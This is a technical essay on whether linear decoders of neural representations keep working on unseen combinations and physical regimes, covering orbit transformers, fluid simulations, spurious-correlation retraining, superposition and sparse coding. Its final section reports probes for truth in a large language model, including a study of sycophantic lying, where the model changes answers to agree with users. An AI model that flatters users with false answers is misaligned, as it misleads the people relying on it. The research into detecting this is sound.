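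Encoders don't always fail when their generators do. Tonnaer studied models that learn from limited supervision about transformations, such as shifts or rotations, and found that their encoders often gave sensible codes for unseen combinations that the generators drew poorly. Montero and Bowers's group also had some success with simpler images. When every picture contained a circle and those with the circle in the middle were withheld from training, the encoder still located the withheld circles correctly. It failed when the object could be a square or a triangle and the pictures with squares in the middle were withheld.

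The researchers suspected that the encoder's success depended on how the two variables affect the pixels. Shape and position interact, because a pixel's value depends on both, whereas floor colour and wall colour in Shapes3D affect separate parts of the picture. They therefore withheld all combinations of certain floor colours with certain wall colours, and the encoder succeeded. It also succeeded on MPI3D when they withheld two shapes against one of the background colours. Both tests withheld a whole range of combinations, so the size of the gap can't be the only reason for the earlier failures.

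This also helps explain the Shapes3D results of Schott and colleagues. Three of the four variables in their composition split were the colours of the floor, the wall and the object, which mostly occupy fixed areas of the picture, so an encoder could pass by looking at a few fixed spots. Schott and colleagues suggested the same explanation, and noted that in MPI3D a network has to find the robot's finger before it can read the colour of the tip.

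### When unseen combinations follow from seen ones

The case where two variables affect separate pixels has a simple mathematical form. A generator is additive if the picture is a sum of parts that each depend on one variable or group of variables:

picture(a, b) = L(a) + R(b)

Lachapelle et al. and Wiedemer et al. both published theory on generators of this kind in 2023. The basic argument can be illustrated with two objects on a black background, one always in the left half of the picture and the other always in the right half. The left object has size a and the right object has size b, each from 1 to 10. L(a) is the picture with the left object at size a and the right half black, and R(b) is the picture with the right object at size b and the left half black.

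Suppose the training set contains only the 19 pictures in which at least one object has size 1. The picture with sizes 7 and 9 is missing, but three training pictures determine it exactly:

picture(7, 9) = picture(7, 1) + picture(1, 9) − picture(1, 1)

In the left half, the last two terms cancel and leave the object of size 7. In the right half, the first and last terms cancel and leave the object of size 9. This is the linear factorization from the previous section, applied to the pixels instead of the representation.

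If a learned generator is also additive and reproduces all 19 training pictures, it must therefore reproduce every combination. Its left part can differ from the true L only by a fixed pattern, and its right part must differ from R by the same pattern with the opposite sign, so the two errors cancel in every picture, including the new ones.

Even if every size occurs in training, the training combinations must also be connected, which means that one can get from any of them to any other by changing one object at a time without leaving the training set. Suppose instead that the training pictures show either two objects of sizes 1 to 5 or two objects of sizes 6 to 10. The learned left part could then add a spurious pattern whenever the left object is larger than 5, and the right part could subtract the same pattern whenever the right object is larger than 5. The errors would cancel in all the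 training pictures, but the pattern would appear in a picture with sizes 7 and 2.

Additivity fails when the objects overlap. A pixel that either object would cover if it were large enough has brightness 1 in picture(7, 1), 1 in picture(1, 9) and 0 in picture(1, 1), so the formula gives 2. The true brightness is 1, because one white object hides the other.

A single object's shape and position are not additive either. To build a square on the right, the formula would add a square on the left to a heart on the right, then subtract a heart on the left. The result has a heart on the right instead of a square, and remnants on the left where the square and heart don't fully cancel. The blurry dots of Liang and colleagues are a milder case. Each dot is the product of a vertical and a horizontal stripe, whereas their sum is the cross that the network produced after training on stripes alone. The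 theory can treat all the properties of one object as a single group, but then that object must occur in training with every combination of its own properties, so the theory gives no guarantee for the squares missing from the right half of dSprites.

Even in the additive case, the guarantee applies to the generator, and a separate encoder trained on the same 19 pictures can still misjudge sizes in new combinations. In those pictures, the sizes of the two objects have a correlation of −0.60, and whenever the right object is larger than 1, the left one has size 1. An encoder that uses only the left half will give the left object's size correctly in every new combination. One that also uses the right half might give the left object's size as 1 whenever the right object is larger than 1, and its training error would be just as low.

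The experimenters could use the correct generator to fix this. They could search for the two sizes whose generated picture matches a given picture, which works as long as no two combinations produce the same picture. Or they could generate the 81 missing combinations and train the encoder on them too, though they would then no longer be new to it. The encoders that passed with floor and wall colours had neither form of help, so they must have learned a suitable rule from the restricted pictures alone.

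## Do decoders of physical quantities keep working in new physical regimes?

In a physics simulation, a law defines the variable that a decoder should recover. The gravitational force between a planet and its star, for example, is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Experimenters can create a new regime by changing the masses, a constant or the boundary conditions. Such changes expose shortcuts. If every star in the fitting set has mass 1 and the planets are equally heavy, a decoder that tracks only the distance can predict the force accurately. Around a star of mass 2 the force at every distance doubles, so the same decoder gives half the right value.

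Two research groups have looked for this force inside the same kind of orbit model, and they came to opposite conclusions.

### Accurate orbits, poor forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The network received the positions of the star and its planets at regular intervals and learned to predict the next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

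To test whether the model had also learned about force, the researchers fine-tuned it, training all its weights further to predict the force on each of the eight planets in our solar system. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the others were poor. They also gave the same kind of labels to an oracle, a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted the force from the two labelled points with the most similar values. The oracle did well, so the labels contained enough information to predict the force.

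They then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of varied solar systems, and applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of the network's predictions. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't involve the distance. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples of the oracle's predictions.

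### How the inductive bias probe works

Force is only one of many quantities that depend on the state of a solar system, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues designed the inductive bias probe to test many such quantities at once. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others when several fit its data. A network that has learned the Newtonian state should, after seeing a few examples of a quantity that depends on the state, extend them to new cases according to the state. The probe has six steps:

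1. Choose a random weighted sum of the numbers that make up the state, and label one point in each of 100 orbits with its value.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these 100 labels.
3. Repeat this with new weighted sums until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
4. Run every copy on the same held-out points, and calculate for each pair of points how similar the predictions are.
5. Do the same with an oracle that receives the true state.
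6. Check whether the pairs that are similar for the oracle are also similar for the network.

For two points a and b, the similarity is

I(a, b) = −average over the copies of (prediction for a − prediction for b)²

If two planets are in almost the same state, the oracle gives them almost the same prediction whichever weighted sum it has learned, so I is close to 0. A network that generalized like the oracle would produce the same values of I, and plotting its values against the oracle's would give points along the diagonal. The transformer's points were far from the diagonal. Its copies often gave similar predictions for very different states, and they often gave different predictions when the states were similar. Vafa and colleagues got nearly the same result when they trained a new network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses.

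An experiment with the board game Othello suggests what such networks rely on instead. The researchers trained networks to predict the next move, then fine-tuned copies on random labels, one per board position. The copies' predictions differed less between boards with the same legal next moves than between boards with different ones. For the transformer, the difference measured 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for the others. Predicting a legal move requires only the set of legal moves, and the networks seem to have generalized partly by that set instead of by the whole board.

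Vafa and colleagues avoided an ordinary decoder because it can't show which description of the state the network uses when several can be decoded. They also wanted to test adaptation to new tasks, which is the purpose of these models. *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, an MIT news article on the study, quotes the view that a system that had learned about the world could "adapt to any possible task".

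### One fixed decoder on a frozen network

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to measure. They instead freeze the network and fit one linear decoder on familiar simulations to predict a physical quantity at the next time step. They apply the decoder to new regimes without refitting it, then use symbolic regression to describe its output. The decoder must use the same weights at every moment of a simulation. Using separate weights for each moment gave lower errors in all their experiments, but the decoder could then be approximating the physics by itself.

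They also derive a bound on the decoder's error. Suppose the network predicts the next state by adding an update to the current state x:

predicted next state = x + g(h)

Here h is the representation, and g(0) = 0. For small updates, g(h) is roughly Jh, a fixed matrix times the representation, and if the network predicts well, Jh is close to the true change in the state. The physical quantity then changes by roughly its slope at x times Jh. If the slope were the same in every state, this would already be a linear decoder. A fixed decoder can use only one slope, so the proof uses the average and adds up the resulting errors:

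mean squared decoder error ≤ C₁ε + C₂K²Var(x) + O(Δt⁴)

The first term depends on ε, the network's prediction error. In the second term, K is the upper limit on how fast the slope can change from one state to another, and Var(x) is the variance of the states. The last term shrinks quickly as the time step Δt gets shorter, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. In an ideal gas like the one in the turbulence simulation, the energy per unit volume is 1.5 times the pressure, so the slope never changes and K is 0. Gravity is harder because the slope of 1/r² is −2 at distance 1 and −0.25 at distance 2, so no single slope fits both.

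The derivation assumes that the quantity is smooth, that slopes and updates are limited in size, and that g is close to linear. The orbit transformer doesn't obviously meet these assumptions, because it picks each coordinate from 7,000 bins instead of adding an update to the last position. The bound also applies to the change in the quantity over one step, while the researchers fitted their decoders to the quantity's next value. And because the bound uses the average slope over the same states as the error, it gives no guarantee for a regime where the average slope is different.

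Internò and colleagues use the bound as a diagnostic, reasoning that the decoder fails if the network predicts badly. An upper bound can't establish this, because a large ε allows a large decoding error without guaranteeing one. Their own results include an exception, in simulations of a red supergiant star. A standard U-Net (a convolutional network that compresses a field and then expands it again) had a prediction error of 0.09 and an average decoding error of 25.6%. Two Fourier neural operators, which process the field as a combination of waves, had lower prediction errors of 0.05 and 0.04 but higher average decoding errors of 95.1% and 92.5%. This may be partly because the researchers took the activations from different places in the two kinds of network.

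### Results in new regimes

They tested the method on three kinds of fluid simulation and on orbits. For the fluids, the target was total internal energy. The new regimes were unseen cooling rates for a turbulent gas layer, different phases of a red supergiant's evolution, and supernova surroundings with new densities and chemical compositions. The table gives the average percentage error in these regimes, with the number of held-out simulations or test sets in brackets.

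| Method | Turbulent layer (9) | Red supergiant (3) | Supernova (27) | Orbits (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear decoder, frozen network | 36.9 | 18.2 | 140.4 | 24.5 |
| Nonlinear decoder, frozen network | 37.2 | 19.1 | 125.5 | 22.5 |
| Fine-tuned last layer | 32.5 | 23.4 | 65.0 | 45.3 |
| Fine-tuned whole network | 41.2 | 21.1 | 18.3 | 81.5 |
| Linear decoder, raw inputs | 58.5 | 88.2 | 142.1 | 65.2 |

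On the turbulent layer, the frozen decoder's estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with the true energy for the best network, compared with 0.32 for a decoder on the raw inputs. This gap may come mostly from the design of the decoders, rather than from the network making energy easier to read. The decoder on the frozen network applies the same few weights to every grid cell and adds up the results. The raw-input decoder has a separate weight for each of the four inputs in each cell of a 128-by-128 grid, or 65,536 weights in all, and the researchers list only nine simulations for fitting it. Pressure is one of the raw inputs, and the energy is 1.5 times the pressure, summed over the grid. A raw-input decoder with the simpler design could therefore compute the current energy exactly, by putting a weight of 1.5 on pressure and 0 on everything else.

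The held-out sets are also small. Successive moments in a simulation resemble each other, so the correlation of 0.91 on the three supergiant simulations is based on little more than three independent tests. In the turbulent layer, the energy falls as the gas cools, so any other property that declines steadily over a run would correlate with it too.

On the supernova, the frozen decoder failed, with a correlation of only about 0.2. Fine-tuning the whole network appeared to succeed, with a correlation of 0.71 and an average error of 18.3%, although the reported spread of that error was just as large, at 18.5 points. Internò and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning taught the network the task and hid that it had not learned the physics. All four networks had predicted the supernova poorly, which supports this reading. Nonlinear encoding doesn't seem to explain the failure either, since a nonlinear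 decoder hardly did better on the frozen network. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the image encoder DINOv3, where decoding errors rose from moderate to intense physical conditions, even with two kinds of nonlinear decoder.

Still, the fine-tuned network did predict energy in surroundings it had not seen. To find out how much of this ability came from the original training, the researchers could fine-tune an untrained network on the same labels. Vafa and colleagues made this comparison for Othello and found that earlier training helped. After fine-tuning to report whether black or white had more tiles, a transformer already trained on the game was right 95.6% of the time, and one without that training was right 75.4% of the time.

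### What the formula search adds

For the turbulent layer, the search's formula for the frozen decoder's output was 1.48 times the pressure, which is within 2% of the true law. But a decoder that followed this formula would have an error of little more than 1% on the current energy, while the actual decoder was off by 36.9% on average, so the formula must leave out much of what the decoder does. The search also heavily penalised formulas with the wrong physical units. Of the four inputs (density, pressure and two velocities), only pressure alone has the units of energy per volume, so a preference for short formulas made a multiple of pressure the likely result from the start.

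For the red supergiant, the search returned 1.45P + 0.42ρv², where P is pressure, ρ is density and v is the gas's speed towards or away from the star's centre. Internò and colleagues interpret the second term as a correction for kinetic energy and point out that it has the right units, but the unit penalty would have made that likely for any term. Internal energy excludes the energy of bulk motion by definition, so the term may instead indicate that the decoder tracks a shortcut correlate.

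The researchers' best formula for the orbits was 0.1/r² plus a sine term. They count this as a recovery of the inverse-square law, but the inverse-square part leaves out the two masses. A simpler formula for the same decoder was 1/(1/r + 1.16), in which the force grows with distance, from 0.46 at r = 1 to 0.79 at r = 10. Vafa and colleagues' formulas also call for caution, because their search found the right law in the oracle's accurate predictions, which doesn't show that it would find a roughly correct law in noisier ones.

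### Did fine-tuning destroy the force?

The contrast is largest for the orbits. The frozen decoder's force estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, but after the whole network was fine-tuned, the correlation was 0.05, with a spread of 0.35. In our solar system, the fine-tuned network's predictions for Jupiter had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true force. The frozen decoder was also inaccurate for some planets. Its correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and its average error for Uranus was about 70% despite a correlation of 0.8.

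Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the weights of the early layers by less than 2% and those of some deeper layers by about 10%. Among the neurons that changed most, the highest correlation between any single neuron and the planet's speed or distance fell by about 0.15, while the highest correlation with mass stayed the same. They call this erasure, but "weakening" is a more accurate word for a fall of 0.15.

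The 0.91 and 0.05 results also differ in training data, not only in freezing. Internò and colleagues list 10,000 trajectories for fitting the frozen decoder, while their fine-tuning data copied the solar-system experiment of Vafa and colleagues, with eight orbits around a single star. Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. Most planets have nearly circular orbits, so almost all the labels were close to 1 and contained little information about how force depends on distance. Internò and colleagues blame these narrow data for the collapse. On the turbulent layer and the supergiant, where the fine-tuning data were broader, fine-tuning the whole network did only slightly worse than the frozen decoder.

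The choice of layer may also have improved the frozen decoder's reported result, because the researchers compared the layers on the 50 test sets and reported the result for the best one. Results can depend strongly on depth. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* finds that in large video encoders, a linear decoder can read speed and acceleration from early layers, but the direction of motion only from an intermediate depth onwards.

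A matched experiment would fit a linear decoder to the frozen network using the same labels used for fine-tuning. If that decoder worked on new stars and the fine-tuned network did not, fine-tuning would be the cause of the failure.

Even then, the objection about narrow data would not apply to all of Vafa and colleagues' evidence. The five strange formulas came from a network fine-tuned on about 9,000 systems, with unscaled forces and stars from 0.5 to 5 times the sun's mass. The inductive bias probe used randomly chosen orbits. Fine-tuning may have damaged the network in these experiments too, but not because the stars lacked variety.

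Much of the dispute comes from treating two questions as one. Internò and colleagues ask whether a single decoder can read the force from the network in new regimes, without fine-tuning the network. Vafa and colleagues ask which rule the network uses to generalize from a few labels to new cases. A network could represent the force in a form that a decoder can find with thousands of varied examples, yet generalize from a handful of labels by some other rule. The correlation of 0.91 is therefore good evidence that the force is approximately decodable, but it doesn't refute the finding that the network fails to generalize based on the Newtonian state. Similarly, poor force predictions after fine-tuning don't show that the network lacked the force beforehand.

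### A network that fits ellipses

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, suggest how a network might predict orbits without using force. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses before Isaac Newton explained them by a force. A network that sees a long stretch of an orbit can likewise fit an ellipse to it and continue along that ellipse.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on simulated orbits and varied how many past positions the network could use. They fitted linear decoders for the force and for properties of the orbital ellipse, such as its length and width. With two past positions, the decoders reached an R² of about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. With 100 positions, they reached about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. The network with the longer history also made better long-range predictions.

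In many studies, an R² of 0.9 for the force would count as recovery, but this network seems to work mainly with ellipses. The force follows from the shape of the orbit and the planet's position on it, so a decoder can find it approximately in a network that fits curves. The correlation of 0.91 in the experiment of Internò and colleagues corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, even after the best possible rescaling. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network that computes forces would generalize to radically new situations. Their decoding results don't test this, because all their simulated stars exert the same pull at a given distance.

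They also examined the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released. A linear decoder could recover the input coordinates from the vectors that represent them, but with an R² of only about 0.86. Nearby positions often had vectors that were far apart, and the network needs accurate positions to compute distances and forces. Later layers may partly correct this, which would fit Internò and colleagues' finding that the force becomes linearly decodable only in the deeper layers.

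In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned orbit models on 25 force labels per orbit, then applied them, without refitting, to orbits with other shapes and star masses. In controlled comparisons, extra training on how the representation of a planet should change as the planet moves improved the predicted direction of the force in the new conditions. The new orbit shapes were within the range of the original training data, so they were new only to the fine-tuning. They also found that a more accurate readout of a physical quantity did not automatically make a model's long-range forecasts more reliable.

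## If a decoder fails out of distribution, is the variable missing?

When a fixed decoder fails on new data, as the energy decoder did on the supernova simulations, the variable may be missing from the representation, or it may be there in full. If it is present, the decoder may have relied on a shortcut correlate, the encoder may represent the variable differently on new inputs, the variable may lie along a curve, or it may share its directions with other variables. Each problem has a different remedy, so researchers can often find the cause by seeing which remedy works.

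### The decoder relied on a shortcut

In the earlier example with a noisy size signal and a clean brightness signal, the decoder's R² fell from 0.86 to 0.01 once size and brightness were no longer correlated. To find out whether size is missing, the experimenters can freeze the encoder and refit the decoder on new pictures in which size and brightness are unrelated. With r = 0, the formula for the weights gives 1/1.5, or 0.667, for the size signal and 0 for brightness. R² rises from 0.01 to 0.67, although the representation hasn't changed.

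| Correlation in the fitting pictures | Weights (size signal, brightness) | R² at correlation 0.9 | R² at 0 | R² at −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (original decoder) | 0.275, 0.652 | 0.86 | 0.01 | −0.84 |
| 0 (refitted decoder) | 0.667, 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| −0.9 | 0.275, −0.652 | −0.84 | 0.01 | 0.86 |

The refitted decoder is less accurate on the familiar pictures, where brightness helped. Refitting also distinguishes this encoder from the one that kept only brightness. Their decoders scored almost the same on familiar pictures, but after refitting on pictures in which size and brightness are unrelated, this encoder's decoder scores 0.67 and the brightness-only encoder's scores 0.

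The bottom row of the table shows how a refit can mislead. If the new pictures reverse the correlation, the refitted decoder scores 0.86 by using brightness with the opposite sign. The brightness-only encoder would reach 0.81 the same way. A refit is therefore informative only if the correlate is unrelated to the variable in the refitting data.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used such a refit to repair image classifiers. The last layer of a classifier is a linear decoder trained together with the encoder. They froze everything below it and refitted it on a small set of images in which the shortcut was no longer correlated with the label. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, has photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In the standard training set, 4,555 of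 the 4,795 images (95%) have the matching background.

They scored each network by its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the pairing of bird and background where it did worst. A network trained with 95% matching backgrounds scored 73.8%, and one trained with 100% scored 38.4%. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, both networks scored about 94%, close to the 95.5% scored by a network trained only on birds without backgrounds. Both had encoded the type of bird well, but the last layer gave the background too much weight. Since the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, they may have learned some of what they encoded about birds before they were trained on the biased pictures.

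The researchers also trained networks from scratch on the MNIST-CIFAR pictures described earlier, which have the easy digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. Two similar datasets replaced the car or truck, one with a 7 or 9 and the other with a coat or dress. When the top half matched the label in every training picture, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A decoder refitted on balanced pictures could still classify the bottom half accurately for the digits and clothes, but not for the cars and trucks. When the top half matched the label in 99% of training pictures, a refitted decoder could classify even the cars and trucks almost as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone.

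Refitting the decoder can thus also support the conclusion that a variable is missing. The result for cars and trucks resembles an earlier one from Hermann and Lampinen, whose networks mostly lost a hard cue they didn't use. A few training pictures in which the shortcut fails seem to be enough to prevent this loss.

Later studies found that refitting the last layer could help even when the refitting set was as unbalanced as the training set. The two-feature example can't explain this, because fitting again at a correlation of 0.9 would just return the old weights. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected an effect called neural collapse, in which training squeezes the representations of each class together. New pictures would still be spread out, so a refit on them might find a boundary with a wider margin. Their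 experiments did not support this. The collapse did not seem to happen within the usual training time, and the refitted layers approached the max-margin boundary extremely slowly. (A logistic-regression decoder may therefore stop well short of the max-margin solution that caused trouble in the earlier example with four pictures.)

The balance of groups in the refitting set was the main factor. Refitting did not improve on the original classifier when the groups were balanced as they were in the training set, but worst-group accuracy rose drastically when they were better balanced. Two methods that had seemed to work without group labels were balancing the groups indirectly. One gives more weight to examples on which the original classifier does poorly, which tend to be those where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Experimenters who don't know which correlate to suspect could refit their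 decoders in the same way.

A refit may also fail because it uses features from the wrong layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes towards the last layer. They refitted classifiers on features selected from all layers and significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

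### The encoder represents the variable differently on new inputs

Suppose one number in the representation encodes size. It equals the true size for filled shapes but half the true size for outlines. A decoder fitted on filled shapes of sizes 1 to 10 predicts half the true size for every outline, which gives an R² of −0.17. A decoder fitted on outlines alone doubles the number and makes no errors, so size is not missing from the representation.

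However, no single linear decoder is perfect for both styles. Even if another number in the representation indicates the style, the best joint decoder has an R² of 0.96 on filled shapes and 0.84 on outlines, because it can add a constant for outlines but can't change the weight on size. If the learner relies on a shortcut instead, one refitted decoder works equally well on old and new pictures.

The same comparison would clarify the image experiments in which the codes of withheld squares shifted towards those of familiar combinations. If a decoder fitted on the withheld pictures could identify the squares, the codes would still contain their shape, but in a different format. If it couldn't, the encoder would probably have lost that information.

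del Rio, Hurtado and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Generalization on Memory-Based Methods in Continual Learning*, ran this kind of comparison on synthetic pictures of ten letters in ten fonts. They left out one font for each letter, or 10 of the 100 pairs. They trained a small convolutional network to recognise the font, froze it, and fitted linear decoders to its representation. A font decoder fitted on the familiar pairs did much worse on the missing ones. When they fitted it on both kinds of pairs, it did well on both. They conclude that the fault lies mainly in the network's linear classifier, since the representation contains the necessary information.

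Another of their results makes this conclusion less secure. They fitted a decoder that treats every pair of letter and font as a separate category. When they fitted it only on familiar pairs, it necessarily got 0% of the held-out pairs right, because it had no examples of those categories. After they added the held-out pairs to the fitting data, its accuracy on them was almost 100%. The representation therefore keeps the new pairs far enough apart for a linear decoder to identify each one. The refitted font decoder could likewise have learned the right font for each of ten new clusters. An encoder with a separate unit for every pair would also pass this test, even though it has no common format for fonts.

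A stricter test would leave out two fonts for each letter, add one of them to the refitting data, and score the decoder on the other. The decoder could then no longer succeed by learning the new pairs individually. Any refit also gives the decoder extra labels, so experimenters should compare the refitted decoder with the random-initialization baseline.

### The variable lies on a curve

Suppose a representation encodes the variable z only as sin(z). Between −0.5 and 0.5, the sine is nearly a straight line, so a linear decoder fitted there multiplies sin(z) by about 1.025 and has an R² above 0.999. At z = 1.5, sin(z) is 0.9975, so the decoder's estimate is about 1.02. But z is still recoverable, since the arcsine of 0.9975 is 1.5.

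A nonlinear decoder does not solve the problem if its labels still come from the old range, because many curves agree on that range and differ beyond it. For example, the first two terms of the arcsine's power series, s + s³/6, are very accurate between −0.5 and 0.5, but at z = 1.5 they give only 1.16. The experimenters therefore need labelled pictures from the whole range. They can then fit a linear and a nonlinear decoder on the same pictures and check whether the nonlinear one is clearly better.

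Past z = 1.57 the sine falls again, and information about z is lost. Both z = 2 and z = 1.14 have a sine of 0.909, so no decoder can tell them apart from the sine alone. A decoder could distinguish them if the representation also contained cos(z), which is −0.42 for z = 2 and 0.42 for z = 1.14. But a linear decoder fitted on z between −0.5 and 0.5 would give the cosine no weight, because it has the same value for z and −z. Angles, such as an object's orientation, might naturally be represented by a sine and cosine.

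Noise can hide a variable where the curve flattens. Between z = 1.4 and z = 1.5, sin(z) changes by only 0.012, about an eighth of its change between z = 0 and z = 0.1, so noise that hardly matters near 0 may make z impossible to read near 1.5.

The pattern of errors helps identify a curve. In the sine example, the estimates fall further short as z grows but stay in the right order up to z = 1.57. A curve that only flattens can't explain the failure of Schott and colleagues' image networks, because the networks' estimates for withheld values correlated negatively with the true values.

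### The representation encodes more variables than it has dimensions

Linear decoders fail on some combinations of variables if a representation is in superposition and its variables combine freely. But the representation may still determine every variable if only a few are non-zero at a time. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that researchers often confuse linear representation with linear decodability. A network may represent variables linearly, by adding up one direction for each, even though no linear decoder can read them back.

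Three variables in two dimensions are enough to illustrate this. Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ lie between 0 and 1, with at most two of them active, and suppose the encoder outputs

first activation = z₁ − z₃

second activation = z₂ − z₃

The decoder must report whether z₁ is above 0.5. The fitting set contains inputs where z₁ and z₂ are active and inputs where z₂ and z₃ are active, while the test set contains inputs where z₁ and z₃ are active. This is one of the splits that Barin-Pacela and colleagues use.

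On the fitting set, the decoder is always right when it reports that z₁ is above 0.5 exactly when the first activation is above 0.5. When z₁ and z₂ are active, the first activation equals z₁. When z₂ and z₃ are active, z₁ is 0 and the first activation is never above 0. On a test input with z₁ = 0.9 and z₃ = 0.6, the activations are 0.3 and −0.6, so the decoder wrongly reports that z₁ is below 0.5. If z₁ and z₃ are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the decoder is right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

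Refitting on all three pairs can't produce a perfect linear decoder either. Consider two inputs:

- z = (0.6, 1, 0) gives the activations (0.6, 1)
- z = (0.6, 0, 1) gives the activations (−0.4, −1)

Both inputs have z₁ above 0.5, so their activations must be on the same side of the boundary. If the boundary is straight, the point halfway between those activations, (0.1, 0), must also be on that side. But the encoder also outputs (0.1, 0) for z = (0.1, 0, 0), where z₁ is far below 0.5. This conflict doesn't arise in the space of the three variables, because the point halfway between the two inputs is (0.6, 0.5, 0.5), where z₁ is still above 0.5. The encoder gives that point the same activations as (0.1, 0, 0). The boundary is straight in three dimensions, but mapping the inputs to two dimensions bends it.

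A nonlinear rule can still recover z₁ exactly. It subtracts the second activation from the first if the second is negative, and otherwise uses the first alone. In either case, it replaces a negative result with 0. For the test input, this gives 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9.

Sparse coding does this for larger problems. It uses a dictionary, which lists the direction that each variable adds to the representation. For each input, it searches for the variable values with the smallest total that reproduce the activations. For example, the activations (0.3, −0.6) could come from any values of the form (0.9 + t, t, 0.6 + t). Since the variables can't be negative, t must be at least 0, and the total is smallest at t = 0, which gives (0.9, 0, 0.6). The search uses only the activations and the dictionary, so it does no worse on unfamiliar combinations.

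Linear recovery can require many more dimensions than nonlinear recovery. For a million variables with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. They give 4,096 dimensions as a typical size for a language model's representation, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but not for linear recovery.

They tested this on simulated representations with 50 to 10,000 variables, withholding certain combinations of active variables:

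- With up to 500 variables, sparse coding with a learned dictionary had an accuracy of 0.92 on the held-out combinations, compared with 0.83 for a linear decoder.
- With the true dictionary, sparse coding was right about 97% of the time at every scale.
- With many more variables, the learned dictionary became poor, and sparse coding fell behind the linear decoder.

They also tested sparse autoencoders, which many researchers use to study language models. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary together with a network that estimates the active variables in a single pass. Decoders fitted to these estimates did not consistently outperform linear decoders on the raw activations. Replacing the single pass with a search over the same dictionary didn't help, because many of the dictionary's directions were substantially wrong.

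If sparse coding works on held-out combinations where a linear decoder fails, superposition is a likely reason for the linear decoder's failure. If sparse coding also fails, the dictionary may be wrong. Experimenters can reduce this uncertainty in a synthetic world, because they know every variable's value and can estimate the dictionary by regressing the representation on the variables.

Superposition can look like a change in the encoder's format. A linear decoder fit only on inputs with z₁ and z₃ active subtracts the second activation from the first and makes no errors on those inputs, but no linear decoder works for all three pairs. In superposition, unlike a change in format, one dictionary describes both familiar and new inputs.

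It is still unknown whether superposition explains transfer failures in language models. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding with a learned dictionary averaged 95.79% accuracy and linear decoders averaged 95.62%, but these tests used only familiar kinds of text. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language.

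### Decoders for truth in language models

Language models are a harder case because nobody designed the variables behind their training text. Researchers can label statements as true or false, but they can't be sure what else differs between the two groups. Most studies of such decoders report AUROC, the probability that a decoder gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and an AUROC near 0 means the decoder almost always gives the negative example the higher score.

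In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) fitted linear decoders to the activations of Llama 3.3 70B on seven kinds of material. Five were true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The sixth was sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In the seventh, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expected false statements and a true one counted as a lie.

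Every decoder had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of material it was fitted on. Decoders fitted on any of the five types of statement transferred well to the other four, but not to the two kinds of lying. The decoder fitted on the pretend-dishonest material had an AUROC of only about 0.28 on the five types. This may be largely because the labels in that material are the opposite of literal truth, so a decoder that had partly learned literal truth there would have learned it with the wrong sign.

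A single decoder fitted on all the material did about as well as the specialised decoders on every kind of material. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions for truth exist and that decoders fitted on narrow data fail to find them. This is strong evidence that poor transfer doesn't prove a variable is missing. It is weaker evidence for one general concept of truth, because the joint decoder had examples of every kind of material and could have combined several specific cues. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general directions may be combinations of specific ones. Fitting a decoder on six kinds of material and testing it on the seventh would be a stricter test.

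Comparing a decoder's weights with those of a decoder fitted on the test material predicted almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) how well the first decoder would transfer. The comparison used a cosine that weights each direction by its variance in the test data. This cosine is mathematically the same as the correlation between the two decoders' outputs on those data, so the close fit is less surprising than it sounds. The ordinary cosine predicted transfer less well (R² = 0.56) because most of the model's 8,192 dimensions hardly vary. Both cosines require labels from the test material.

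Further training can also change where a model represents a variable. Decoders fitted on other types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version. In both versions, a decoder fitted on the sycophantic lies themselves scored much higher.

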